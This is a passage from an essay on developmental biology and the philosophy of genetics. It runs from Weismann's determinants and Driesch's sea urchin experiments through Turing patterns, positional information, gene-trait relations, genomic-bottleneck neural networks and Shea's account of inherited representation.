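August Weismann gave the best-known account of such a structure in *The Germ-Plasm* (1892), having given up on an epigenetic theory after several attempts. He proposed that the nucleus of the egg contains a "determinant" for every part of the body that can vary independently. In his theory, each time a cell divides, its nucleus shares out the determinants unequally between the two new cells, until a muscle cell has only determinants for muscle and a nerve cell only determinants for nerve. A separate line of cells keeps the full set for the next generation. The determinants are not arranged as the organs are, so the egg contains no miniature of the body, and Weismann's theory keeps the part-by-part correspondence between egg and body without pre-existence.

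One of Weismann's arguments was about birthmarks. A small patch of skin can differ between families by heredity while the rest of the skin stays the same. Weismann thought this would be impossible unless the egg contained a small element for that patch. But the birthmark shows only that some difference in the egg affects the patch, not that the egg contains anything that corresponds to that patch alone.

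Hertwig thought Weismann had only moved the problem of development to "an invisible region" without solving it. One of his objections was that nobody could examine a determinant, so no experiment could test the theory. This was too harsh, because the theory made a definite prediction about what happens when cells divide, and Hertwig himself helped to test that prediction.

Hertwig's other objection has lasted better. Saying that the egg has separate elements for muscle and nerve, each of which goes to its own place, does little to explain why the embryo develops those tissues where it does, because it only redescribes the embryo in smaller pieces. He wanted Weismann to say how the determinants were built and how their arrangement produced the result, in at least as much detail as a chemist's structural formula gives for a molecule.

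In Hertwig's theory, every cell receives the same hereditary material, and cells become different because of where they lie and what surrounds them. He compared them to people, who take up different occupations because of their place in society, not because they were born with different trades.

### Half an embryo or a small whole one

*Experimental Embryology* (1909) lists some of Roux's reasons for siding with Weismann, such as the natural occurrence of half-formed animals and the fact that in many frogs' eggs the first division runs along the midline of the future body. If each of the first two cells receives the determinants for one side of the frog, either cell alone should make half a frog.

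Roux tested this directly in 1888. Kearl's *Contributions to the Development of the Embryo* describes how Roux pricked one of the first two cells of green frogs' eggs with a fine needle. At first the eggs either failed to develop or developed normally, so on the third day he began heating the needle. Most of the eggs then died and a few developed normally, but in a small proportion only the unpricked cell survived, and it grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that an embryo is a mosaic whose pieces develop independently because the fate of each is already determined within it.

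Hans Driesch expected to confirm this when he repeated the experiment on sea urchins in the spring of 1891. He could separate their cells completely, whereas Roux's dead cell had stayed attached to the living one. In *Entwicklungsmechanische Studien*, Driesch reports that he put 50 to 100 eggs at the two-cell stage in a small tube and shook them as hard as he could for five minutes or more. This gave him at most about ten separated cells at a time, many of them dead, but he eventually collected about fifty that could develop.

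For most of a day, Driesch's separated cells developed as Roux would have predicted. A normal embryo of sixteen cells has four small ones at one end. When each separated cell had divided into eight, most of the groups had two small cells, just as half of a normal embryo would. By evening they were open half-spheres. Driesch thought they would probably die in the night, but in the morning he found complete, round embryos swimming, half the normal size. They later became complete larvae.

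Growth alone can't explain this result if the egg contains a miniature or a mosaic, because half a miniature sea urchin would grow into half a sea urchin. It also contradicts Weismann's account of the first division. If that division had sent the determinants for the left side into one cell and those for the right side into the other, neither cell could have made both sides.

Driesch's lecture *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development* describes later experiments in which he squeezed sea urchin eggs between glass plates. Normally the first eight cells form two rings of four, one above the other. Under pressure they formed a single flat sheet, so nearly every nucleus had the wrong neighbours. If the nuclei had contained different determinants, the larvae should have had parts in the wrong places, but they were normal.

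Roux defended his theory by replying that each cell keeps a "reserve" of complete hereditary material, which comes into use when an injury makes it necessary. This was not absurd, since animals do repair injuries, and Weismann had already assumed something similar to explain how they regrow lost parts. But the reply weakens the theory. If every cell has a complete set of determinants, having them can't explain why a cell becomes muscle and not nerve. Something else must determine which ones take effect, and the obvious candidate is the cell's position among the others, as Hertwig believed. Hertwig expected the same reply from Weismann, and added that his own distorted frogs' eggs would require such a reserve in thousands of cells.

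In 1997, Ian Wilmut's team reported cloning Dolly the sheep by placing the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell in an egg. Even in an adult's cell, then, the reserve would have to contain everything the nucleus contributes to forming a whole animal.

Biologists took longer to explain why Roux's frog embryos had developed as halves. T. H. Morgan killed one of the first two cells, as Roux had done, and found that the survivor made half an embryo if he left it alone but could make a whole one if he turned it upside down, which let the cell's contents rearrange. Kearl, in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, adds that Jesse McClendon got whole embryos from separated frog cells in 1910. So Roux's result was real, but it came from how the material was arranged in the surviving cell.

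An egg can still have some structure before it divides. Driesch and T. H. Morgan cut away material from one side of undivided eggs of comb jellies, which look rather like jellyfish. They didn't touch the nucleus, yet the larvae had defects on one side. The egg of a comb jelly therefore has some layout outside its nucleus, and a coarse one may exist even in sea urchins. Driesch thought that every egg must at least have a top and bottom and a left and right, or nothing could orient the animal.

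One critic, Haacke, told Hertwig that anyone who attributed so much organisation to the egg was already a preformationist. Hertwig answered that he combined the two views: the egg is highly organised, but many features of the adult depend on relations among many cells and so can't have counterparts in a single cell. This seems right, and it leaves rather little of the old dispute. Nearly everyone by then accepted that the egg was organised, and the remaining question was whether its organisation matched the adult's part by part. Driesch's experiments did not count against predetermination, since the cells he separated still developed into normal sea urchins. This impressed Driesch so much that he eventually decided no mechanism could explain it and became a vitalist.

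### The organizer

Hilde Mangold, working with Hans Spemann, showed that one part of an embryo can change what another part becomes. She took a small piece of tissue from the dorsal lip of a newt embryo, the upper edge of the opening where cells fold inwards, and grafted it into an early embryo of another newt species. The host developed two joined bodies, each with its own axis. Cells of the two species differ in colour, so Mangold and Spemann could see that the host's own cells had helped form the second body.

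Those host cells would ordinarily have become something else, so their fates were not yet fixed. Spemann called the dorsal lip the "organizer". The graft might only have released a substance that triggered a response the host's cells could already make. The experiment gives no reason to think that the graft contained a plan of a newt and imposed it on its neighbours, although the name can suggest this. Embryologists proposed that a chemical spreads from the organizer, becoming less concentrated with distance, and that cells respond to its concentration.

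### Patterns that nothing depicts beforehand

The mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1952 how chemicals could produce a pattern where there was none. In a simple example, a sheet of identical cells all contain the same two chemicals, an activator and an inhibitor. The activator causes cells to make more of both. The inhibitor slows production of the activator and spreads from cell to cell faster than the activator does.

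By chance, one cell will have slightly more activator than its neighbours, so it makes still more activator and also more inhibitor. Much of the inhibitor spreads to the surrounding cells before it can stop the rise in the first cell, and it holds down the activator in those cells. Further away the inhibitor is weaker, so another peak can form. This produces fairly evenly spaced spots or stripes.

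This is surprising because spreading usually evens things out. Two cells are enough to show how it can do the opposite. Let a be how much more activator one cell has than the other, and h how much more inhibitor. Suppose for simplicity that the activator stays where it is, and let d measure how fast the inhibitor passes between the cells. With invented reaction rates, the differences change like this:

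a′ = a − h

h′ = 3a − (2 + d)h

If d is 0, any small difference dies away, because the extra activator soon produces enough extra inhibitor to cancel it. If d is greater than 1, too much of the extra inhibitor escapes into the other cell, and the difference grows. (In real cells it would stop growing when the chemicals ran short.)

In Turing's model, nothing in the starting state depicts the spots or has a part for each one. The rates at which the chemicals react and spread determine roughly how far apart the spots will be, but a chance fluctuation can determine exactly where they form. So the model involves neither pre-existence nor part-by-part layout, and it predetermines only some features of the outcome.

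Biologists have since applied the model to the colours of fish and the hair follicles of mice, among other things. It is hard to show that a real embryo works this way, because another mechanism could produce a similar pattern. Conrad Waddington also objected at the time that no real egg starts out uniform. Comb jellies support his objection, although a sheet of skin later in development could be nearly uniform.

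Lewis Wolpert's 1969 theory of positional information gives cells a larger role. A chemical spreads from a source at one end of a tissue, so its concentration at each cell indicates how far the cell is from the source, and the cell responds to that concentration. Wolpert's example was the French flag. If nine cells in a row have concentrations of 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 10, and each cell turns blue above 65, red below 35 and white in between, the row becomes three blue cells, three white and three red.

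In Turing's model, the chemical pattern looks like the finished one because its peaks are where the spots will be. In Wolpert's model, the concentration falls steadily across the tissue, and stripes appear only when the cells respond to it. The same gradient could produce a different pattern in cells with different thresholds.

The flag also shows how a fragment could make a whole. If the row is cut down to three cells and the chemical again falls evenly from 100 just beyond one end to 0 just beyond the other, the cells have concentrations of 75, 50 and 25, so one turns blue, one white and one red. The result is a complete flag a third of the size, much like Driesch's small sea urchins. A heritable change in one cell doesn't require an element for that cell either. If a mutation raises the upper threshold from 65 to 75, the third cell in the original row turns white and the other eight stay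 as they were. Weismann's birthmarks could arise the same way.

There is good evidence for Wolpert's kind of mechanism in fruit flies. In 1988 Wolfgang Driever and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard showed that a protein called bicoid is most concentrated at the front of the embryo, and that its concentration controls the formation of the head and thorax. The mother's genes supply the protein, so the concentration gradient depends on how she prepared the egg.

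### Whether genetic instructions repeat the mistake

By the 1970s many biologists described development as carrying out a genetic program. The geneticist François Jacob wrote that "each egg therefore contains its entire future". Wolpert had adopted a similar view by 1975, when he and Julian Lewis hoped for a theory that would let biologists compute the adult from the genetic information in the egg.

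Susan Oyama, one of the main founders of developmental systems theory, thinks that this is preformation again. In a passage that Pagnotta quotes, she complains that most theories try to explain a form by citing "a prior instance of that very form". The psychologist Daniel Lehrman had made a related complaint about instinct in 1953. He argued that if we explain a chick's pecking only by calling it innate, we stop asking how the chick comes to peck.

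The complaint is fair to Jacob's sentence, but less so to the hope of computing the adult. One can compute every triangle on the squared paper from the rule and the first square, and the rule still doesn't contain any triangles. If the egg's program is like that rule, it involves predetermination without a part-by-part layout. It may still be wrong, since alligators need to know the temperature too, but it doesn't commit Weismann's mistake of explaining each part by an earlier counterpart. (Some biologists accept the old label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 defence by Deichmann of preformation based on DNA, which depends on the fact that organised matter passes from parent to offspring.)

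Explanations of skill are open to the same complaint. Suppose a psychologist says that a pianist can play a sonata because her brain contains a description of it. If the only evidence for the description is that she plays the sonata, and its supposed parts are just the parts of the performance, then Hertwig's objection applies, because the psychologist has only moved the sonata to an invisible region. Ramsey's objection to tacit knowledge was similar.

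A player piano shows where the parallel fails. A paper roll with a hole for every note passes over a metal bar, and air going through each hole sets off a hammer. The roll lays out the tune part by part, which is the kind of layout Weismann proposed for the egg, yet it does explain the music. With a different roll the same piano plays a different tune, and an extra hole adds a note. There is also no regress, because the bar responds to whatever hole is over it and doesn't have to contain the tune.

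Oyama has a point that a prior instance of a form can't explain where the form first came from. The roll doesn't explain how anyone came to compose the tune. But it can explain this evening's performance, and a separate account of the composer can explain the roll. Similarly, years of practice can explain a pianist's memory and natural selection can explain a genome, whereas the only explanation Bonnet had for his miniature was the creation.

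A stored description has no effect unless something responds to it. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger missed this in 1944 when he called the chromosomes "architect's plan and builder's craft all in one". Pagnotta gives an example in which the effect of an RNA triplet depends on the equipment that translates it. In most cells, the triplet AUA adds the amino acid isoleucine to a protein. In the mitochondria of vertebrates, which have their own equipment for making proteins, it adds methionine.

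DNA is much like the roll when it comes to the order of amino acids in a protein, because biologists can point to the triplets and to the machinery that responds to them one by one. Nobody has found a stretch of DNA related to a nose in that way. A mutation that changes the shape of noses isn't enough to show such a relation, for the same reason that a birthmark wasn't. Anyone who speaks of instructions for a nose still has to say what responds to them and how the nose results.

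A learned skill could resemble either the roll or the squared paper. The robot that stored the number 0.7 for its sticky door resembled the roll in one respect, because changing the stored number changed its choices predictably. The fielder who runs so that the ball seems to move at a constant speed is more like the squared paper. He follows a definite path, but nothing in him has to lay it out beforehand. Practice need only have left him with a tendency to speed up or slow down when the ball seems to do so, and no part of that tendency corresponds to any stretch of the path.

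## What the genome encodes and how it relates to traits

A baby who inherits two faulty copies of a gene called PAH may grow up with a severe intellectual disability or hardly any sign of illness, depending on what it eats. Without knowing the baby's diet, biologists can work out how the fault changes a protein, but not what will happen to the baby. A fixed code links triplets of DNA to amino acids, but the link between genes and traits such as height or intelligence isn't a code.

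### From triplet to amino acid

One common fault in PAH changes a single triplet from CGG to TGG. CGG codes for arginine and TGG for tryptophan, so the cell makes a protein with tryptophan where arginine should be. Anyone can look this up in a table of the 64 triplets. Apart from a few exceptions, such as the triplet that mitochondria treat differently, the same change would cause the same substitution in another gene or in another species, including plants.

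Small adapter molecules connect the triplets with the amino acids. One end of an adapter fits a particular triplet, and the other end carries a particular amino acid. An organism with different adapters could therefore use CGG for something other than arginine. Francis Crick suggested that the code was a "frozen accident", meaning that it could easily have been different when it first arose, but a change now would alter a great many proteins at once. Some philosophers think this arbitrariness makes it a real code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records one doubt about this view, which is that almost any relation looks arbitrary if there are enough causal links in the middle.

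In 1958 Crick defined "information" as "the precise determination of sequence", either of the letters in DNA and RNA or of the amino acids in a protein. Making a protein also takes energy and raw materials, but Crick thought the essential problem was how a cell joins the amino acids in the right order. In *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, the philosophers of biology Stotz and Griffiths call information in this sense "Crick information". They quote letters from 1998 in which Crick still described "information" as a convenient shorthand for a causal effect.

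Crick's "central dogma" is a claim about information in this sense. Sequence information can pass from DNA or RNA into protein, but it can't pass back out. If a chemist swaps one amino acid for another in a finished protein, no cell will change the gene to match.

### From gene to trait

PAH codes for an enzyme that converts phenylalanine, an amino acid in food, into another amino acid, tyrosine. Without a working enzyme, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and brain, a condition called phenylketonuria (PKU). *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* list irreversible intellectual disability, seizures and movement problems among the effects of untreated PKU. In 1953 Horst Bickel reported that a diet low in phenylalanine helped a child with the disease, and in the 1960s Robert Guthrie developed a simple test that made it possible to screen newborns. According to *Molecular genetics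 of phenylketonuria and tetrahydrobiopterin deficiency in Jordan*, starting the diet in the first two or three weeks of life nearly abolishes the symptoms, although some patients treated this early still have lower IQ scores than comparable people without PKU.

The diet changes the effects of having the wrong protein, but it doesn't repair the gene, and TGG still leads to tryptophan. So the fault in PAH can be called a fault "for" intellectual disability only if we assume an ordinary diet.

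PKU is unusually simple because it starts with one gene. Height is more typical. In 2010 a large consortium found 180 places in the genome where common variants are associated with differences in adult height. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that these explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in height, while studies of twins suggest that genetic differences account for about 80 per cent.

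If all 180 variants were equally strong, each would explain about 0.056 per cent of the variation in height. Suppose that heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, and so a variance of 49, and that half of all the copies of a gene in the population are the taller version. If each taller copy adds *a* centimetres, the gene contributes *a*²/2 to the variance. Setting this equal to 0.056 per cent of 49 gives an *a* of about 0.23, so each taller copy adds a little over two millimetres.

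A larger study by Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, tried to find all such variants. According to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases*, it found 12,111 single-letter variants independently associated with height in data from 5.4 million people. In people of European ancestry, these account for nearly all the heritability due to common variants. The map is much less complete for people of other ancestries.

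Traits that depend on many variants are called polygenic. Most variants are pleiotropic, meaning that each affects several traits, and many have effects that depend on a person's other variants. A table that matched each variant to a single trait, as the genetic code matches each triplet to an amino acid, would therefore be wrong about nearly all variants.

These percentages describe differences between people. A heritability of 80 per cent for height means that genetic differences account for 80 per cent of the variation in height among the people studied, not that genes made 80 per cent of each person's height. Having two legs depends heavily on genes, but genetic differences explain little of the variation in the number of legs, because nearly everyone has two and accidents cause many of the exceptions.

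### Information and control

The usual measure of how much one thing indicates about another is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

A low ring count on the forester's stumps carried one bit. Mutual information averages such figures over every combination of a value of X with a value of Y, and for all hundred stumps it comes to 0.61 bits. Like correlation, it is symmetric, so swapping X and Y does not change it.

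This symmetry is awkward for anyone who wants to say that genes carry information about proteins in some special way, since the proteins carry just as much about the genes. Stotz and Griffiths get rid of it by measuring what happens when somebody interferes. They write Ĉ for a cause that an experimenter sets by hand, and measure

I(Ĉ; E)

which is the mutual information between the experimenter's settings and the effect. They call this the cause's specificity. A highly specific cause gives fine control over its effect, and Stotz and Griffiths propose that a causal relationship in biology counts as informational when it is highly specific.

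Suppose an experimenter sets one triplet in a gene to each of its 64 possible values equally often. The resulting amino acid, counting "stop" as one more possible outcome, then has an entropy of about 4.2 bits. The triplet fully determines the outcome, so its specificity is also about 4.2 bits. Now suppose she leaves the triplet alone and removes or restores the ribosomes, the structures that build the protein. The cell either adds the usual amino acid or adds nothing, so the ribosomes' specificity for this outcome is at most 1 bit. The cell needs both the triplet and the ribosomes to make the protein, but only the triplet gives control over which amino acid it adds. Changing the protein doesn't change the gene, so the protein's specificity for the gene is zero, and the central dogma corresponds to this asymmetry in the measure.

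The measure depends on how often the cause takes each value. If all the values are treated as equally likely, it shows how much control the cause could give. Using the frequencies that actually occur shows how far the cause explains the observed differences. If every mouse in a colony has CGG at a certain position, the specificity of that triplet is 4.2 bits on the first calculation and zero on the second.

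### A trait that depends on two things at once

Suppose a plant has one of two versions, or alleles, of a gene, and grows in either cold or warm soil. All four combinations are equally common. The plant has red flowers in two of them:

| | Cold soil | Warm soil |
|---|---|---|
| **Allele A** | white | red |
| **Allele B** | red | white |

Half of the plants with allele A have red flowers, and so do half of those with allele B, so the allele on its own carries 0 bits about flower colour. But in warm soil every plant with A has red flowers and every plant with B has white ones, and in cold soil the colours are reversed. Once the soil is known, the allele carries 1 bit, which is enough to determine the colour.

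Two geneticists could both measure correctly and still disagree about whether a gene affects flower colour. One who collected plants without recording the soil would conclude that the gene has no effect, while one who grew all her plants in a warm greenhouse would conclude that it determines the colour.

If 90 per cent of the soil is warm and the two alleles are still equally common, the allele now carries 0.53 bits about the colour, because A usually means red. The soil carries none, because half the plants in warm soil are red. The plant itself works the same way as before. The philosopher and geneticist Richard Lewontin used this kind of dependence to argue that we can't normally divide the responsibility for a trait between genes and environment. PKU supports his argument. The PAH gene explains who develops the disability where everyone eats an ordinary diet, but diet explains most of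 it among people who all have two faulty copies.

### The parity thesis

Swapping the words "allele" and "soil" in the table of flowers would not change any of the calculations. Developmental systems theorists, including Griffiths, thought that something similar holds for development in general. Their parity thesis is that the causes of development do not divide into one role that only DNA plays and another that only everything else plays. They pointed out that, besides DNA, parents pass on cell membranes, other parts of the cell and chemical marks attached to the DNA, which also make offspring resemble them.

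They had another good argument against treating correlation as the special property of genes. Most acorns rot, so an acorn's genome correlates better with rotting than with growing into an oak, yet nobody would say it carries instructions for rotting.

Critics of the thesis have mostly accepted that genes are one cause among many, but have looked for a role that sets them apart. Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison argued in 1996 that the informational role of genes is distinctive but not unique, since some other mechanisms, such as song learning in birds, also have it. Ulrich Stegmann has objected that the thesis has several versions. The claim that genes and temperature are both causes is true but trivial, while the claim that they play the same kind of causal role is interesting but much harder to defend.

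The triplet and the ribosomes are a problem for that second version, because both are necessary but only the triplet is highly specific. But DNA is not the only source of specificity. In animals and plants, a cell often cuts an RNA copy of a gene into pieces and joins only some of them, which is called splicing. It may also change single letters of the copy. One gene can therefore lead to several proteins, and other molecules in the cell help to determine which. Stotz and Griffiths conclude that these molecules carry Crick information too, and that the environment can affect a protein's sequence through them. The biologist David Nanney anticipated something like this in 1958, the year of Crick's definition, when he described DNA as a "library of specificities" and said that other mechanisms must determine which of them a given cell expresses.

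Splicing carries much less information than DNA when measured by how much control each could give. Choosing among a thousand ways to splice a gene takes about 10 bits, whereas a gene with 300 triplets can specify more than 1,200. However, nearly all of a person's cells have the same DNA, so DNA explains almost none of the differences between a muscle protein and the version another tissue makes, while splicing may explain a great deal.

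Griffiths and Stotz have since retreated from the stronger versions of the parity thesis. They accept that DNA and RNA have a distinctive role as templates for proteins, and that the inheritance of these molecules was the key innovation in the evolution of heredity. Their revised position seems right. But the distinctive role is in determining sequences, which is no reason to think that genes determine height or flower colour in the same way.

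### Blueprints, programs, recipes and resources

Biologists have used several comparisons to describe how a genome relates to a body. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue in *The Genomic Code* that each is flawed.

A *blueprint* has a part for each part of the building, the kind of layout Weismann expected to find in the egg. It shows the finished building but doesn't explain how to build it. Two builders who follow the same blueprint should produce the same building, whereas animals with identical genomes differ even when raised in nearly identical conditions.

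Development proceeds in steps, as a *program* does. Ernst Mayr introduced the comparison in 1961, and François Jacob and Jacques Monod did so independently. But "program" can mean either the steps an embryologist observes or something in the DNA that produces them. Biologists want to explain the observed steps, and using one word for both can make it look as if they already have. No one has found a list of instructions in the DNA that a cell carries out one after another.

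A cook following a *recipe* only has to combine the ingredients and heat them, and no recipe describes the chemical reactions that follow. Mitchell and Cheney like this aspect of comparing the genome to a recipe, because DNA doesn't have to encode the laws by which proteins fold or membranes stretch. But they complain that the comparison offers little insight into the mechanism.

Developmental systems theorists prefer to call the genome a *resource*, one of many that an embryo draws on. Mitchell and Cheney call this "decidedly vague". This criticism seems fair, since milk is also a resource and the term doesn't distinguish the genome's role from that of food.

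### The genome as a generative model

Their own proposal compares the genome to part of a neural network called a variational autoencoder. Suppose that such a network trains on pictures of rectangles, each picture having 10,000 pixels. The network must squeeze every picture through a layer with only four units and then rebuild it from what is left. It can do this if the four units give the rectangle's height, its width and the two coordinates of its centre. The half of the network that reduces the picture to four numbers is the *encoder*. The numbers are *latent variables*, and the half that turns them back into a picture is the *decoder*. After training, the decoder can draw new rectangles from new numbers, which makes it part of a generative model. ("Variational" means that the encoder produces a range of likely values for each number, from which the network picks one at random, so its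 pictures vary.)

| Part | In the network | In biology | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Turns a picture into a few numbers | Evolution | Nothing turns an animal's body into its genome |
| Latent variables | The few numbers | The DNA sequence | DNA also helps to make the decoder |
| Decoder | Turns the numbers into a picture | The cells of the embryo | Cells build new decoders as they divide |

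The encoder is the weakest part of the comparison. An autoencoder can take a picture it has never seen and immediately produce the numbers for it. Evolution instead works on populations over many generations, as some genomes leave more copies than others, and each new animal inherits the result. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge this difference, and also that mutation and selection are unlike the usual way of training a network.

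The decoder is a better match, but in an embryo it changes as it works. A fertilised egg already contains proteins that act on its DNA. As cells divide, they make different proteins, which make different stretches of DNA available for use. Variation in the network comes from picking the latent variables at random, whereas in an embryo it comes from the random movements and collisions of molecules during development, which is why genetically identical animals don't turn out the same.

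It is also unclear what counts as a latent variable. Mitchell and Cheney identify the latent variables with the letters of the DNA, but they also describe the genome as a network whose weights are the strengths with which regulatory proteins bind to DNA. In an autoencoder, the weights stay the same for every picture, while the latent variables vary. DNA seems to play both roles. The letters in which two people differ are like latent variables, whereas the DNA that everyone shares, which produces the basic machinery of the cell, is more like the decoder's weights. Mitchell and Cheney partly concede this when they allow that the genome and the egg together might be the generative model.

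Despite these problems, the comparison describes the relation between genes and traits better than a blueprint does. The decoder makes the rectangle's sides straight without any of the four numbers specifying it. Similarly, a short sequence can lead to a complicated body if the cells and the laws of physics supply the rest. Unlike a height or a width, a latent variable in a real network usually affects many features of the picture, as a pleiotropic variant affects many traits. Each feature also usually depends on many latent variables, as a polygenic trait depends on many variants.

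Breeders can change one trait without changing all the others, perhaps by selecting for several variants whose other effects cancel out. Similarly, in networks that draw faces, changing several latent variables together can often alter a face's age without altering its expression. Suppose one variant makes a dog taller and its coat longer, and another makes it taller and its coat shorter by the same amount. A breeder who selects for both gets taller dogs without changing their coat length, although neither variant affects height alone.

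Mitchell and Cheney think the comparison could develop from a metaphor into a formal theory. They connect it with a drawing that Conrad Waddington published in 1957, in which a cell is a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. Pegs beneath the landscape represent genes, and ropes attached to them pull on the surface. Many ropes act together, so no single gene determines a valley. Biologists can now measure the activity of every gene in single cells and fit landscapes of this kind to the data. But Mitchell and Cheney list the model's "data format" among their open questions, so it isn't yet a theory that could predict a dog's traits from its DNA.

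### Squeezing a network through a small genome

One part of the proposal, that a small code can produce a large and capable structure, is easier to test. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a mismatch between the size of the genome and the size of the brain. Recording which of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* connect with which would take at most about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. But listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, and the human genome holds about 10⁹. It must therefore contain rules for wiring rather than a list of connections. One such rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size.

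Simple rules like that don't produce a spider that can build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues used two artificial networks to see whether compact rules could produce useful abilities. The large p-network does a task, and the small g-network represents the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it once for every pair wires the whole p-network.

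They trained the two networks in turns. The p-network trained on its task for a while, and then the g-network trained to reproduce the p-network's weights as closely as possible. They rewired the p-network with the g-network's imperfect copy and repeated the cycle. They tested how well the p-network performed after rewiring, before any further training.

A p-network with 636,010 parameters classified about 98 per cent of handwritten digits correctly after ordinary training. A g-network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a p-network that scored 94 per cent without any training of its own. With 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer, the score was still 79 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights, the score fell to the level of guessing, so the g-network had captured the arrangement of the connections and not just their typical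 sizes.

Results on other tasks varied. On small colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent accuracy, against 89 per cent for full training. In the video game BeamRider, the p-network kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, allowed much less compression. At 4.9-fold compression it ran well and with a normal gait from the start, whereas networks trained without compression often learned to move it forward by tumbling or sliding on its back. The compressed version also adapted faster when gravity increased by half.

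Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that the bottleneck would extract general knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Wiring for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. Wiring for the colour photographs helped with recognising house numbers, particularly in the first layers, which respond to simple features. Compression gave networks a head start on the photographs but didn't make them learn any faster afterwards.

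The experiments also give the g-network help that a real genome lacks. What the p-network learns is passed directly back to the g-network, whereas what an animal learns does not rewrite the DNA it passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic but argue that the overall effect resembles natural selection. In the digit task, the labels of the input neurons also encode their positions in the picture, so the g-network is given part of the layout. The ratios are still far below the 100,000 to a million that the human cortex would require, although they calculate that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

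In a follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to memory, using a network built from copies of one module. In the easier of two tasks, the network receives a string of ones and zeros and must output whether the latest digit matches an earlier one. In the harder task, it must output whether the number of ones among the last *n* digits is odd or even, for every *n* up to some limit. The researchers add a module each time the limit goes up by one. A small g-network generates the links between modules, while ordinary training sets the network's outputs.

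Each module has 80 neurons, so every link between two modules has 80², or 6,400, weights. A network that remembers up to 40 digits has 38 such links, which makes 243,200 weights to train directly. The g-network needs far fewer parameters, and the number hardly grows as modules are added. Hamidi and colleagues give no single compression ratio because it depends on the number and size of the modules. The wiring the g-network produces is so regular that three to seven basic patterns are enough to rebuild 90 per cent of a link, however large the modules are.

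Hamidi and colleagues also report that with modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks withstood random changes to their weights better than directly trained ones. This result is less secure because they added changes of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, whose weights differ in scale, so the changes may have been relatively smaller in one kind. Some of their g-networks were also slow to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

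In both studies, changing one parameter of the g-network alters many connections, and each connection depends on many parameters, so no parameter stands for a particular connection. The g-network still determines every connection it generates, much as the rule for the squared paper determined every triangle.

### Concepts that develop after the wiring

Shuvaev and colleagues' g-network can connect any two neurons because it has their labels from the start. The genome may be able to do something similar for the retina, whose cells are in much the same place in everyone. It is less clear how the genome could do this for anything that depends on what a person learns.

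Natural selection would have trouble building in a fear of death through a circuit that detects thoughts about death and sets off fear. The circuit would have to connect to the cells that are active when someone thinks about death. But people acquire the concept of death during childhood, and which cells come to carry it depends on their experience and everything else they have learned. When the genome guides the wiring of a baby's brain, no cells carry the concept yet, so the circuit has nothing to connect to. An engineer would have the same trouble writing a rule, before training a neural network, to pick out the activations that will later carry the concept of a tree.

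If this is right, the genome can't build in many human tendencies directly, such as jealousy about a partner's affairs or spending more on a failing project because one has already spent so much. It would have to produce them indirectly, through simple responses to sights, sounds and bodily states, together with a general ability to learn. People who are blind from birth use some areas of the brain quite differently from sighted people, yet they care about their families just the same. This counts against the suggestion that concepts always end up in roughly the same part of the brain, where a built-in circuit could detect them.

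The best reply is that a circuit can work without advance information about where a concept will be. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, normally its mother, and soon learns to recognise her in particular. The genome supplies only a crude detector for large moving things and a short period in which to learn. What the duckling learns then replaces the detector in guiding what it follows. Ducklings that hatch in front of a person may follow the person instead, which fits this account.

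So the genome can attach a response to a learned concept without locating the concept beforehand, if some simpler cue accompanies the thing itself at the right time. This limits the argument more in some cases than in others. A mother's movement can serve as a cue, and so can the relief of hunger, which bodies were regulating long before any animal had a concept of food. But death and money already spent have no particular look or smell that could serve as one.

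## Whether the genome represents anything

A duckling has to learn which animal is its mother, but an ostrich needs no experience to grow calluses where its body will touch the ground. It hatches with these patches of thickened skin in two places. Calluses normally grow in response to rubbing, but nothing has rubbed the embryo there. Conrad Waddington proposed in 1942 that natural selection had favoured one or more genes that start the same skin growth without rubbing.

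If Waddington was right, the embryo grows skin suited to ground it has never touched. Shea (2012), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, argues that it can do this because its genes represent how the ground will affect it. Stotz and Griffiths reject much of this argument but call Shea's theory the most thoroughly developed of its kind, so it is a fair test of whether genomes represent anything.

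### Four conditions and one gene

Shea starts with conditions that could apply to any state, in a brain or elsewhere. Let R be a type of state and C a condition in the world. Rs have the content C if:

1. A consumer responds to R, and to other states in the same range, with different outputs, each with its own evolutionary function.
2. Rs carry correlational information about C.
3. The fact that they carried this information helps to explain, in evolutionary terms, why the system exists now.
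4. C is the particular condition that made the consumer's response to R successful in the past.

Unlike Millikan, Shea requires the state to carry information as well as to have a consumer.

In the ostrich, R is G, the version of the gene that produces calluses before hatching. The consumer is development as a whole, from the copying of G into RNA to the growth of the skin. It responds to G by producing calluses, and it produced none in response to earlier versions of the gene.

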